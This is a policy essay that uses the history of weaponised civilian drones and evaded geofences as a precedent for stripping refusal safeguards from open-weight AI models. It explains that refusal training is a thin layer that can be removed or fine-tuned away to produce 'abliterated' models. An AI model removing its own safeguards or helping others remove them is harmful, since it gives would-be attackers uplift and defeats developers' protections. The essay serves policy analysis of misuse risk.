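# Armed civilian drones as a precedent for removing safeguards from open-weight AI models

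## What is being compared, and when does one case count as a precedent for another?

Consumer drones and open-weight AI models are both civilian products that people can alter after the maker sells or releases them. In the 2010s, the Islamic State fitted hobby quadcopters with mechanisms for dropping grenades, according to Paterson and Khalil's *The ungoverned sky* (2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute. In the 2020s, people began downloading AI models that developers had trained to refuse dangerous requests, then altering the files so that the models stopped refusing. This took minutes with models from Meta and Google, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

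The drone case is several years older, and there is a record of what governments, manufacturers and armed groups tried. That record could save AI policymakers some guesswork if it is a precedent, but it could mislead them if the two cases are only superficially similar.

### The drone and its limits

The drones discussed here are small uncrewed aircraft sold to civilians. A quadcopter has four rotors, which let it take off vertically and hover. Its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, keeps it level, so the operator mainly has to steer. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of how criminals, terrorists and states might abuse AI, contrasted these self-stabilising drones with the hard-to-fly ones of a decade before. A drone's payload is whatever it carries, which is usually a camera but on an armed drone is the munition.

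Drone makers put limits into the firmware. The best known is geofencing, software that stops a drone from flying in listed areas, such as the surroundings of an airport. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, explains that the drone stores each forbidden area as a polygon of GPS coordinates and the software checks the drone's position against these areas. Entries can also include permitted hours or height limits, according to *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021). At the boundary, the pilot gets a warning and the drone hovers. A weaker version, geo-awareness, only warns the pilot, who decides what to do. Remote ID is a radio signal that doesn't restrict flight but transmits the drone's identity and position, and the position of its operator or take-off point, so that the authorities have some chance of finding the person responsible.

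These features concern where a drone flies and who is flying it, not what it carries, so a quadcopter carrying a grenade can stay within every limit in its firmware.

### The model and its safeguards

An AI model that answers questions is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A computer sets the weights automatically during training. It runs enormous amounts of text through the model, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights after each error to make later predictions slightly better. By the end, the weights encode much of what was in the text, including grammar, chemistry, and any harmful material the developer didn't filter out beforehand. At this stage the model has no settled habit of refusing and will continue almost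 any text.

The developer then trains the model further, on a much smaller set of examples in which the right response to a dangerous request is to decline. This adjusts the same numbers as before, producing a tendency to refuse rather than a separate lock in the file. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, separates what a model is able to do from what it is willing to do, and describes refusal as a thin layer over the ability. Removing this tendency produces a stripped model, which other writers call "abliterated" or "uncensored". A stripped model keeps much of the original's ability, though the removal can reduce its performance somewhat.

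Training to refuse is one of several safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. How many of the others apply depends on where the model runs. Users reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and shut accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) traces the regulatory problem to people's ability to run and adapt the model locally, without continuing to depend on a central provider. On a private computer, the developer's filters and account checks no longer apply, and the training to refuse is most of the remaining protection. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen data. People do this for good reasons, such as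 making a model work in a minority language, and for bad ones. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards or to restore an ability that its developer left out.

The developer also cannot take the file back, because each download is a complete copy that works without any connection to its source. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts from more than 30 countries, calls open-weight release irreversible for this reason. A hosting platform, where people download model files, such as Hugging Face, can delete its copy. That is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who saved the file can still run it or post it elsewhere. An inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for customers, can decline to offer a model, but this does not affect copies on other machines. The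 developer of a closed model can change it for every user by changing one service.

### Removing a limit and adding a part

"Modification" is the usual word for what happens in both cases, but it covers two quite different acts. One is removing a limit the maker built in, and the other is adding something the product lacked.

Arming a civilian drone mostly means adding something to it, whereas removing a model's safeguards takes something away. The Islamic State's quadcopters came from the factory with no grenade, no way to release one, and no built-in rule against carrying one, so there was little to remove. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that an attacker has to obtain both the drone and the payload. A model without its safeguards no longer refuses, but it can explain only what the original had already learned.

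The opening comparison therefore matches an added capability with a removed safeguard. A model stripped of its safeguards is most like a drone whose owner has disabled its geofence. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, report that armed groups, including the Islamic State, have used openly available software to get round no-fly zones. An armed drone is most like a model fine-tuned to do something dangerous that it could not do before. *Public Safety*, a study of open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, raises that possibility when it notes that users can fine-tune them on specialised data and perhaps increase chemical and biological risks.

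The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Preventing removal means making the product's limit harder to take out, but addition can be prevented without changing the product, by restricting what is added. According to the 2018 survey, developed countries already have fairly effective controls on explosive materials. Those controls work against an armed drone whatever the state of its firmware. If explosives laws kept drones unarmed in some country, we would therefore learn very little about models, at least for harms that consist entirely of words or code.

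The distinction is less clear for physical harms. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that the design of a new toxin is a problem only if someone can also make and distribute it. A person who wants to kill and has a model without safeguards may still need materials, equipment and skill, much as a person with a civilian drone still needs a grenade.

### Who has made the comparison

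Writers on security have mentioned drones and AI together for years, mostly in passing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* explicitly contrasted the two in 2018, before open-weight chatbots existed. The Chinese company DJI then had about 70 per cent of the consumer drone market, and according to the paper, this concentration made drone hardware easier to understand and govern than AI software. The paper also described controls at the point of sale as much more feasible for hardware than for software.

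Anderljung and Hazell used drones to opposite effect, to argue that society should sometimes restrict what AI systems can do. They listed drones' preset geofences among existing restrictions on capability, along with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. They give the example one sentence and do not mention there that a determined owner can disable the fence. Elsewhere in the paper they warn that users with full access to a model could probably disable its safeguards, but they do not connect this to geofences.

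Some of the parallels are only in vocabulary. The Lowy Institute's brief calls disabling a drone's geofencing and remote identification "jailbreaking". In AI, that word normally means using prompts to make a model misbehave without changing its weights, so the parallel is slightly inexact. Gomes applies a drone term to AI, listing "geofencing" among possible controls on AI chips.

Other authors treat drones and AI as members of one family of threats. Cronin (2020), in *Power to the People*, places robotics, autonomous systems and AI in a centuries-old trend of open technologies reaching violent groups; the title of the review by Hammes (2020), *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, gives the trend's span. In this view, older technologies are the precedent for both drones and AI. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, forecasts that terrorists will combine the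 two in a single weapon by running open models on drones. The podcast by Heim, Lushenko and colleagues (2026), *Synthetic Biology, Drones, and AI*, discusses civilian drones and language models together as dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses.

Righetti and Boulanin come closest to a systematic comparison, but in the opposite direction. They ask what robotics, including drones, can learn from AI and other fields where openness has received more thought, and they warn that not all of the guidance transfers. None of these works argues at length that the history of armed or unlocked drones is a precedent for AI models with their safeguards removed, and there appears to be no published work that does.

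That absence is a little surprising, because AI policy is full of comparisons. Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), from brains to electricity to nuclear weapons. Consumer drones are not on the list, though robots and "killer robots" are. Maas worries that choosing a comparison also favours a particular policy. In one experiment he describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style remedies, although policing stayed ahead in both groups. Advocates of different policies on open-weight models choose comparisons that support their positions. Meta has defended open release by comparing it to open-source software, as Lawfare notes, and Gomes, who wants international mechanisms, looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

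Maas also shows how such a comparison can go wrong. People debating whether to publish risky AI research drew an analogy to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can then patch it. The analogy fails when AI misuse exploits weaknesses in people and institutions, because those are hard to fix.

### The test for a precedent

In an argument from precedent, one expects a later case to turn out like an earlier one because it shares the features that led to the earlier outcome. A shared feature supports the argument only if it helped to produce that outcome, and a difference weakens the argument only if it would have changed the outcome. Drones and open-weight models share many features that may be irrelevant by this test. For example, Chinese companies are leading suppliers of both, and both have keen hobbyists.

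In November 2025, DJI announced that it would abandon hard geofencing worldwide in favour of warnings. Whether this suggests that safeguards in open-weight models will not last either depends on why DJI made the change. If it did so because owners kept altering the firmware on their drones, the explanation carries over, since people who download a model also have the file and can alter it. If most owners never tampered with geofencing and DJI simply no longer thought it worth the trouble, the case is a precedent only if AI developers face similar incentives.

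A difference between the two cases can also strengthen the argument. If sales controls failed with drones, which someone has to build, ship and sell one at a time, similar controls should do worse with a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Inferring from a success is riskier, because a control that worked on drones may have depended on their being physical objects. Failures may therefore carry over to models more readily than successes, though not always. For example, radar can miss a small aircraft, a failure that has no counterpart in a model.

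For drones and models, three possible causes deserve the closest look. The first is who makes the alteration and what resources it takes, since an alteration that requires a workshop and a supply line spreads differently from one that a single person can make on a computer. The second is whether the dangerous capability comes from the product itself or from something the user has to find elsewhere. The third is how copies spread and whether anyone can stop them.

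The comparison should cover the harm that followed and the controls that worked. Harm has to be measured against what people could already do by other available means. What a tool lets someone do beyond that is called uplift, and an army that already has mortars may gain less uplift from a quadcopter than a lone attacker would. A model may likewise provide little uplift if its answers can be found with a web search. For each control that worked against drones, the comparison has to establish whether it acted on the aircraft, the payload, the pilot or the airspace, because someone running a model at home may have no payload to buy and has no airspace to cross.

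## Who has turned civilian drones into weapons, and how much harm did it do?

Hobbyists, militants and criminal groups have all armed civilian drones, with very different results. The best-known hobbyist used an armed drone to roast a turkey. The Islamic State carried out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month at the peak of its campaign in 2017, and armed groups in Colombia have averaged more than one a day in 2026. Most attacks seem to have killed nobody, but the death counts are poor and leave out people killed by other weapons that drones helped to target.

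### The hobbyist

In July 2015, an 18-year-old from Clinton, Connecticut, posted a 14-second YouTube video of a hovering drone with a semi-automatic handgun on top. The gun fired four shots into a wooded area, according to Connecticut Public's *Video of Unmanned "Drone" Firing a Handgun in Connecticut Raises Legal Questions* (2015). The drone was homemade rather than a modified consumer product. A second video, in December, showed an eight-rotor drone scorching a turkey carcass on a spit with a flamethrower. The flames sometimes reached about twenty feet, according to the resulting federal court ruling, *Huerta v. Haughwout et al* (Meyer, 2016). Neither video shows anyone getting hurt.

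The authorities had trouble finding a rule that the teenager had broken. Connecticut had no law specifically against weapons on drones, and a year later Meyer saw no sign that state or local police had charged or were investigating the family over the devices. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, served subpoenas on the teenager and his father, demanding sworn testimony and a long list of records, including those of any advertising income from the videos. They refused to comply, arguing that the legal definition of an aircraft was so broad that it could cover baseballs and pizza dough, and that the FAA had to state the limits of its authority before it could investigate them.

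In July 2016 Meyer ordered them to comply because an agency may gather information to find out whether something falls under its rules. He did not decide whether the FAA could punish people for what they flew over their own land, since the case did not require it. The statute refers to "navigable airspace", and he thought it far from clear that Congress meant to regulate every object flying in a backyard, or that it could do so under the Constitution.

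The harshest response came from his university, Central Connecticut State, which expelled him. Officials there said he had threatened to shoot people at the school. He denied it and said the drones were the real reason, according to WHDH's *Man who flew weaponized drones loses bid to return to school*. A judge dismissed his lawsuit, and on appeal the Connecticut Supreme Court treated the case as one about threats of gun violence and the limits of free speech on campus, according to Penn's *Declaratory Judgment Law Supreme Court Opinion*.

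Costa's *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization*, an article for a United Nations crime research institute, also uses the case as an example of what people can learn and share online. People post YouTube tutorials on attaching weapons to consumer drones, and the team behind one entertainment series fitted its drones with flamethrowers, rockets and paintball guns. Most of these people call their projects experimental. Costa worries more about the audience, because viewers, many of them young, comment that they would like to build the same thing. The article gives no example of a viewer who went on to hurt someone. The hobbyists therefore seem to have done almost no direct harm, and nobody has measured the harm done by people who copied them.

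### The Islamic State's bombing campaign

The Islamic State first killed with a drone in October 2016, when a bomb hidden in a fallen drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center, describes how quickly the group's drone attacks increased after that. In January 2017 the group released a video with nearly a dozen examples of quadcopters dropping munitions on its enemies. By the spring, as Iraqi forces fought to retake the city of Mosul, it was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 such attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a 24-hour period early that year when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. American aircraft controlled the sky higher up, but the troops had only small arms to use against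 the drones.

Arming a single drone was easy. Rassler cites a description of the release mechanism as something a "sophisticated high schooler" could put together. Keeping up a hundred attacks a month was much harder and took something close to a state. The group needed territory, which gave it factories, machinery, explosives and room to work, and it bought drones through companies in at least seven countries. It also ran the programme like a government department. Iraqi forces in Mosul found printed forms with pre-flight and post-flight checklists and boxes for the type of mission. Fighters had filled some of them in during 2015, at least a year before the bombing campaign escalated.

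Despite that effort, the drones' bombs killed few people. Military officials believed that the total was more than a dozen, and Rassler concludes that the campaign did not cause a large number of deaths. Even at the lower rate of 60 attacks a month, two months of that spring would mean 120 attacks, so the great majority must have killed no one. The number of injuries is less certain. Rassler writes that the bombs injured dozens, but also quotes a surgeon in Mosul who estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten drone victims a day. Two weeks at that rate would mean at least 140 injured people in a single hospital. The surgeon may have been describing an unusually bad period, or official accounts may have missed most of the wounded.

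A count of the victims of drone-dropped bombs also leaves out people harmed by other weapons that drones helped guide. Drone operators watched the streets of Mosul and guided suicide drivers through them by radio or phone, and they helped mortar and rocket crews correct their aim. Records would list anyone killed that way as the victim of a car bomb or a mortar. The drones also frightened many more people than they hit. One resident told a reporter that nobody could leave the house without constantly checking the sky.

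Islamic State drone attacks declined as quickly as they had risen. As late as June 2017, a soldier near Raqqa in Syria said that drones bombed his side's positions 15 or 16 times a day. In all of September, there were only seven reported sightings of the group's drones. An attack usually begins with a sighting, so attacks had really fallen unless people had stopped reporting sightings.

Several things changed at about the same time. During the summer, US aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders whom officials held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. The US military thought the strikes had worked, at least in the short term. The Islamic State was also losing power, troops had learned to expect drones, and more equipment for stopping them was reaching the front. DJI had also blocked its drones from flying over large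 parts of Iraq and Syria. Rassler does not estimate how much each of these contributed, which would be difficult with so many changes in so few months. The loss of workshops and territory is the most plausible main cause, because the scale of the campaign had depended on them.

The method remained in use after the programme ended. Iraqi government forces, who had been its targets, were among the first to copy it. Hamas used it in the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which involved more than 100 modified commercial drones, according to Paterson and Khalil. Some carried explosives into Israeli forces' surveillance equipment, which limited what those forces could see and slowed their response. Others dropped munitions on tanks, soldiers, first responders and civilians. Hamas also flew attack drones that day that it had built itself rather than adapted from consumer products.

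Deaths caused by the altered drones would be hard to count separately. The drones probably contributed most by helping gunmen cross the border before the army could react, and the gunmen would have been dangerous without them. The uplift from the drones was that they gave Hamas a cheap way to hit targets it would otherwise have had to reach by rocket or on foot.

### Mexico and Colombia

Mexican authorities seized one of the country's first known armed drones at a traffic stop in October 2017, the year the Islamic State's drone attacks peaked. Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Illicit Innovation*, a June 2025 report by Henry Ziemer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel adopted armed drones particularly keenly and has a unit of drone operators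 with its own insignia. The usual weapon is a quadcopter that hovers over its target and drops an explosive, much as in Mosul.

Later totals are hard to use. *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (Sainz, 2026) reports more than a thousand attacks between 2020 and 2026, drawing on the ministry's records, private consultancies and ACLED, a project that logs political violence around the world. It also reports at least 221 "lethal" incidents between 2021 and 2025 but 77 deaths, which cannot be right because each lethal incident would involve at least one death. *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* (Zarate, 2026) reports attacks in 17 states and gives what looks like the same figure, about 220, for all incidents involving organised crime's drones in those years, which makes more sense.

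The count of 221 incidents is far too low, because the ministry had already counted 600 attacks between the start of 2021 and the middle of 2023. Whoever compiled the smaller figure presumably used a narrower definition or relied on incidents that reached the press. The smaller count makes the drones appear much deadlier. The 77 deaths come to about one for every three of the 221 incidents, but fewer than one for every seven of the ministry's 600 attacks, which cover only half the period.

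Official information on casualties is even more limited. According to Firstpost, the Mexican army first acknowledged in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers, in the state of Michoacán, but it did not say how many. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla Trejo, said that drone attacks had fallen a great deal, but Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* points out that he gave no figures or time period. Only a month earlier, Fortune's *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026), an Associated Press story, had reported that the cartels' use of these weapons was growing. Mexican authorities had published no recent nationwide figures on explosive devices, so outsiders have little evidence to check either account.

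Drone attacks began later in Colombia, and the figures there are more recent. Most of the attackers are guerrillas rather than cartels, chiefly the National Liberation Army (ELN). CSIS reports that the country's first lethal drone attack killed a ten-year-old boy in July 2024. Between January and May 2026, Colombia's ombudsman recorded 121 attacks, up from 49, with 21 people dead and 145 injured, according to Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026). Libreta de Apuntes' *En 2026, van 145 heridos y 21 fallecidos por ataques con drones* (2026) attributes the same casualty figures to the United Nations, so the two articles probably repeat one count rather than confirm each other.

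By 1 October the year's total had reached 318, or one attack every 20 hours, according to The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026). If that figure is comparable with the ombudsman's, there were about 24 attacks a month up to May and about 49 a month afterwards. On 7 November, drones carrying explosives struck an army base in Santa Rosa del Sur, killing three soldiers and wounding eight, according to The Rio Times' *Drones Hit Colombian Army Base, 3 Dead* (2026).

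Drone attacks in Colombia have clearly become more frequent, but individual attacks do not seem to have become deadlier. ACLED recorded at least 11 deaths from drones there in the first five months of 2025. Deaths had roughly doubled by the same months of 2026, while attacks rose about two and a half times. The comparison is loose because the two death counts come from different organizations.

In Mexico and Colombia, drones kill far fewer people than guns do, and CSIS argues that armed groups value them mainly for spreading fear. About 600 residents of one town in the Mexican state of Guerrero reportedly fled constant drone attacks in 2023. In Catatumbo, the Colombian region where the ELN began an offensive in early 2025, fighting drove more than 54,000 people from their homes, and drones probably contributed. Death counts don't include this harm, which is also harder to attribute to drones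 because people who flee a war are usually fleeing more than one weapon.

Other criminal groups have followed. When police in Rio de Janeiro raided the Comando Vermelho gang in 2025, its members dropped bombs on them from drones, according to Ginn, who writes on arms control and organised crime.

### Which groups take up drones, and when

Many violent groups could have bought a drone in these years but did not. Chávez and Swed, two researchers at Texas Tech University, assembled data on 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019 to find out which characteristics went with having a drone programme. They were testing the impression, given by earlier writing, that armed groups with drones were mostly jihadists who held territory in the Middle East and had Iran's backing.

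Groups sponsored by Iran were more likely to adopt drones, but the strongest predictor was a group's ties to other armed groups. Groups that attacked more intensively and groups that trafficked drugs were also more likely to adopt them. The correlation with ties may well exist because allies share know-how, but well-connected groups could also be richer or better organised.

Chávez and Swed's study is better evidence about who acquires drones than about who drops bombs from them, because a drone programme need not involve weapons. Many groups use drones only to film or to scout. The study's data also stop in 2019, just before the number of attacks in Mexico rose sharply.

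Terrorism researchers have applied the theory of punctuated equilibrium to armed groups' use of drones. The theory comes from evolutionary biology and holds that species stay much the same for long periods, then change in short bursts. On this account, the years from the 1990s to 2014 were a long plateau. Groups experimented with drones, and Hezbollah and Hamas developed them with Iranian help, but none achieved much with them as weapons. The burst lasted from 2014 to 2018, when the Islamic State showed what cheap consumer drones could do. During a second plateau, other groups mostly copied its methods. The main exception was the Houthi movement in Yemen, which acquired long-range military drones with Iranian support.

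The same researchers forecast that the war in Ukraine will set off another burst, with armed groups' drones gaining in numbers, speed and range. By March 2024 the Ukrainian military was acquiring at least 50,000 first-person-view drones a month, at a few hundred dollars each. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and usually flies it straight into the target. Many of the parts are commercial, so groups without state backing may be able to do some of the same. They may also get direct help. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent about 150 of these drones and some 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024.

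The forecast has some early support. In April 2025 a video appeared to show the first use of a first-person-view drone by a Mexican cartel, although CSIS notes that the drone failed its mission. In July 2026 an Italian prosecutor warned that mafia groups were acquiring drones from the war's black market, according to Ginn. It is too soon to call these scattered cases a burst. The forecast also has no firm date, which makes it hard to disprove.

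The plateaus can also be misleading, because the number of people using a method can keep growing after the method itself has settled. The second plateau supposedly ran from 2018 to 2024, yet partway through it the Mexican ministry's count rose from 5 attacks a year to 233. The Islamic State's videos had been public since January 2017, but it took four years for attacks to become common in Mexico and seven for the first death to occur in Colombia. An observer in 2020 could have concluded from the Mexican figures that criminals had seen the technique and weren't interested.

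If drones are any guide, a low count of incidents in the first few years after people learn to remove safeguards from AI models is weak evidence that the harm will stay low. The drone precedent isn't strong evidence of a coming surge either, because drones spread through groups that were already fighting and already had explosives.

### Plots outside war zones

Away from wars and cartel territory, people have planned armed drone attacks for more than a decade, with very little success. Paterson and Khalil find that such plots have increased sharply over the past five years, and they describe many of them. In 2011 US authorities arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to fly drones carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol in support of al-Qaeda. In 2023 British police arrested a PhD student for using a 3D printer to build a drone for the Islamic State that would destroy itself on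 its target. In 2024 American authorities stopped a teenager in Arizona who meant to attack the Phoenix Pride parade and another person who meant to blow up a power station in Nashville. In October 2025 a jihadist plot against Belgian officials was foiled. A month later police in Queensland, Australia, arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material, homemade guns and a bomb mounted on a drone.

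In all six cases, the authorities stepped in before an attack. In two other attempts on the list, attackers flew drones carrying explosives to target heads of government. Attackers with links to defectors from the Venezuelan military sent two drones at President Nicolás Maduro in 2018, and Iraqi insurgents attacked the home of the prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in 2021. Both men survived. Paterson and Khalil also say that far-right extremists used drones to target a power station in Pennsylvania in 2020, but they do not give the outcome. They report no deaths from armed drones in any of these cases.

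Extremists have had more success with unarmed drones. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used a drone to survey his targets beforehand, then killed with guns. The attacker in one of the two attempts to assassinate Donald Trump during the 2024 campaign also used a drone for reconnaissance. An ordinary camera drone is enough for this, with no explosives to buy and nothing to build.

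The police's success in all six cases probably overstates how safe these countries are. The cases are examples rather than a complete count, and a plotter who gave up or crashed the drone may never have been noticed. But a successful drone bombing in a Western city would be extremely hard to miss, and the list contains none. Several of the plotters ran into trouble well before they could fly, because they had to gather explosives or build a weapon while the police were looking for people doing so. The Islamic State and the cartels did not face this obstacle because they control territory and already have munitions.

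## What became of the safety limits that drone makers built in?

DJI began building no-fly zones into its drones in 2013, and in November 2025 it started replacing the last of them with warnings that do not block flights. The removal of these limits by others is the part of the drone record that most resembles removing safeguards from an open-weight model. By 2017 a company was selling the removal of such limits for about $350, and by 2025 a group of Russian volunteers claimed to have altered a quarter of a million drones. However, this does not seem to be why DJI stopped blocking flights. The limits probably prevented many careless flights, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

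### The first no-fly zones

On 26 January 2015, a DJI quadcopter crashed on the grounds of the White House. Its pilot worked for a US intelligence agency and had flown it there by accident, according to Techdirt's *You Don't Own What You Bought*. Two days later, *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (Kedmey, 2015) reported that DJI would stop its drones from flying within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington. *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (sUAS News, 2015) reproduces the company's press release, which also promised no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports and limits to stop drones from crossing national borders. Techdirt objected that DJI was altering products people had already bought.

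In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) predicted that the zones would "fail in all the ways that DRM fails". DRM, or digital rights management, is the copy protection that publishers put on music and films. Schneier didn't list the ways it fails, but the usual argument is that buyers have the locked product at home and can spend as long as they like trying to break the lock. Only one of them has to succeed, because the rest can copy the method.

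Several readers replied under the post that he had misunderstood the zones, which they said were meant for pilots who didn't know the rules, not for those who intended to break them. Another reader predicted that each time the software wrongly grounded someone in their own backyard, that person would have a reason to remove it.

By the end of February, DJI had withdrawn the Washington update because of bugs. Siegel (2015), in *DJI rolls back buggy update that restricted D.C. flights*, wondered whether the company was also worried about liability. In November, DJI announced a more flexible system that included temporary restrictions and let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves (Fortune, 2015). In the strictest zones, a drone's motors would not start. If a drone entered one anyway, it landed itself, and the pilot could steer it only sideways on the way down.

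### Iraq and Syria

In February 2017, DJI used the same software in a war zone. An engineer at a counter-drone company noticed that no-fly zones had appeared over large parts of Iraq and Syria between 24 and 27 February, while Iraqi forces were attacking western Mosul. He concluded that DJI meant to ground the Islamic State's drones, according to The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory*. Two of the zones covered all of Mosul, and DJI at first made no public comment, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists*.

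Reporters doubted almost at once that this would work. Engadget noted that a competent programmer could probably get round the zones, and that the Islamic State had built many of its drones from parts, so those drones didn't run DJI's software. It also asked whether the zones would hamper Iraqi forces. In April, the drone news site DRONELIFE (2017) wrote that evading the zones was not considered very difficult.

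These were judgements about how easy evasion would be, not accounts of the Islamic State doing it. Righetti and Boulanin report that the group used openly available software to get round no-fly zones, but that doesn't show how many of the drones over Mosul had altered firmware. Rassler's study for the Combating Terrorism Center puts the peak of the group's drone campaign in the spring, after the zones appeared, which is still discouraging for DJI. Some of those drones may have been homemade, and others may never have received the update, since a drone kept offline would have kept the old map.

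### The trade in removing limits

By June 2017, a Russian company was charging about $350 for modifications that let DJI drones enter no-fly zones and climb above their built-in ceiling of 500 metres, as Reagan (2017) reported in *Russian Drone Mod Jailbreaks DJI Safety Feature*. The company told customers to obey local law and said they were responsible for their own flights, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Other people were reportedly sharing ways around the limits online.

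DJI's head of European public policy told Motherboard, for *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software*, that the safety systems were "advisory" and meant to help "the average responsible person" fly safely. Schneier's readers had said nearly the same thing two years earlier. By describing the systems this way, DJI conceded that the limits were never meant to stop someone determined to remove them.

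On 1 August DJI announced that a recent firmware update had fixed the reported problems, and warned that its warranty did not cover damage caused by modifications. *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo* (Murison, 2017) reports that one of the modifiers said the update had come out weeks before and made no difference. Owners could go back to older versions of the firmware, which were still in circulation and which DJI had no way to recall.

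Many of the people who wanted the limits gone had lawful reasons. The Russian company said that DJI took too long to approve flights even for customers with the right documents, that its limits were often stricter than local law, and that firefighters, emergency services and police were asking for the modifications. The company had a commercial interest in saying this, but DJI later conceded much of it. In the United States, the FAA has an automated system that can instantly approve a flight near an airport, but a pilot with that approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review. DJI admitted in 2025 that this was a particular problem for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. It also admitted that its airport zones, which followed an international standard, did not always match the FAA's map.

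If a limit blocks only wrongdoers, only wrongdoers will pay to remove it. DJI's limits also blocked surveyors and fire crews, so a company could sell the removal openly and point to respectable customers. An AI model that refuses too many harmless requests may create a similar demand for removing its safeguards.

### The "1001" firmware

People began removing these limits on a much larger scale in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian armies were both flying DJI quadcopters, although the company opposed military use and had stopped selling to both countries. That July, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front opened a Telegram channel, and a few weeks later it released "1001", an altered version of DJI's firmware.

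According to Shakirov in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, stopped the drone from transmitting its identity, and let it fly without satellite navigation so that false GPS signals could not divert it. These changes made the drone harder to find and divert, and so more useful to someone who already had munitions, but they did not arm it.

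The group did not publish its firmware, "1001". Soldiers or their suppliers had to take each drone to a service centre, where staff installed the firmware from a special laptop that received updates from the group's server. Shakirov thinks the group wanted to keep the firmware away from civilians and from the Ukrainians. After removing the manufacturer's controls, the group had imposed its own, and these may have failed too, because there are occasional reports that a version leaked.

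The group said it had altered 100,000 drones by 16 August 2024 and 200,000 by 2 March 2025, and the service centres claimed 250,000 by the end of May. Some experts, including the analyst Sam Bendett, questioned the earlier claims, which outsiders cannot verify. Shakirov finds the numbers plausible because they imply roughly 500 to 560 drones a day, or only one or two for each of the more than 400 service centres. This shows only that the network could have done the work, and the group had good reason to exaggerate. The totals also count installations rather than drones in service, and the war must have destroyed many of the altered drones.

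In July 2025, attackers broke into the group's servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The group said nobody had tampered with the firmware, but it told the service centres to disconnect their laptops as a precaution, and installation stopped. Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov suspects Ukrainian intelligence, which had taken credit for disrupting a similar Russian project in February 2024. He expected the pause to reduce Russia's supply by 500 to 560 altered drones a day, though "1001" was not the only way to alter them.

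The group had kept its firmware off the open internet, an arrangement more like a closed model than an open-weight one. This gave the volunteers some control over who used their work, but it also let their enemies interrupt it by attacking a single point. If the volunteers had published the file, shutting down one server would have stopped very little. The attack presumably had no effect on drones that already had the firmware.

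### From blocking to warning

In January 2024, DJI replaced its no-fly zones, which had blocked flights, with warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including France and Germany. DJI (2025) announced the same change for most of its consumer and business drones in the United States from 13 January 2025. Pilots approaching an airport or prison would see an on-screen alert but could keep flying. On 17 November 2025, DJI began extending the change to all its remaining markets, and it planned to close its service for unlocking zones early in 2026 (DJI, 2025).

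DJI's main stated reason for removing geofencing was that responsibility lies with the operator, a principle it attributed to aviation regulators. DJI pointed out that it had introduced geofencing voluntarily, when there were few rules for small drones, and that regulators had not made it compulsory in more than a decade. They had chosen other measures, such as Remote ID. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers" (*China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*). Paterson and Khalil list the US Remote ID requirements among rules that mandate geofencing, which seems to be a mistake.

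DJI also said that geofencing had always been an educational tool, never an enforcement one. This is hard to accept, because the software kept the motors from starting. Murison made much the same objection in 2017, when DJI said it was merely providing information to its customers.

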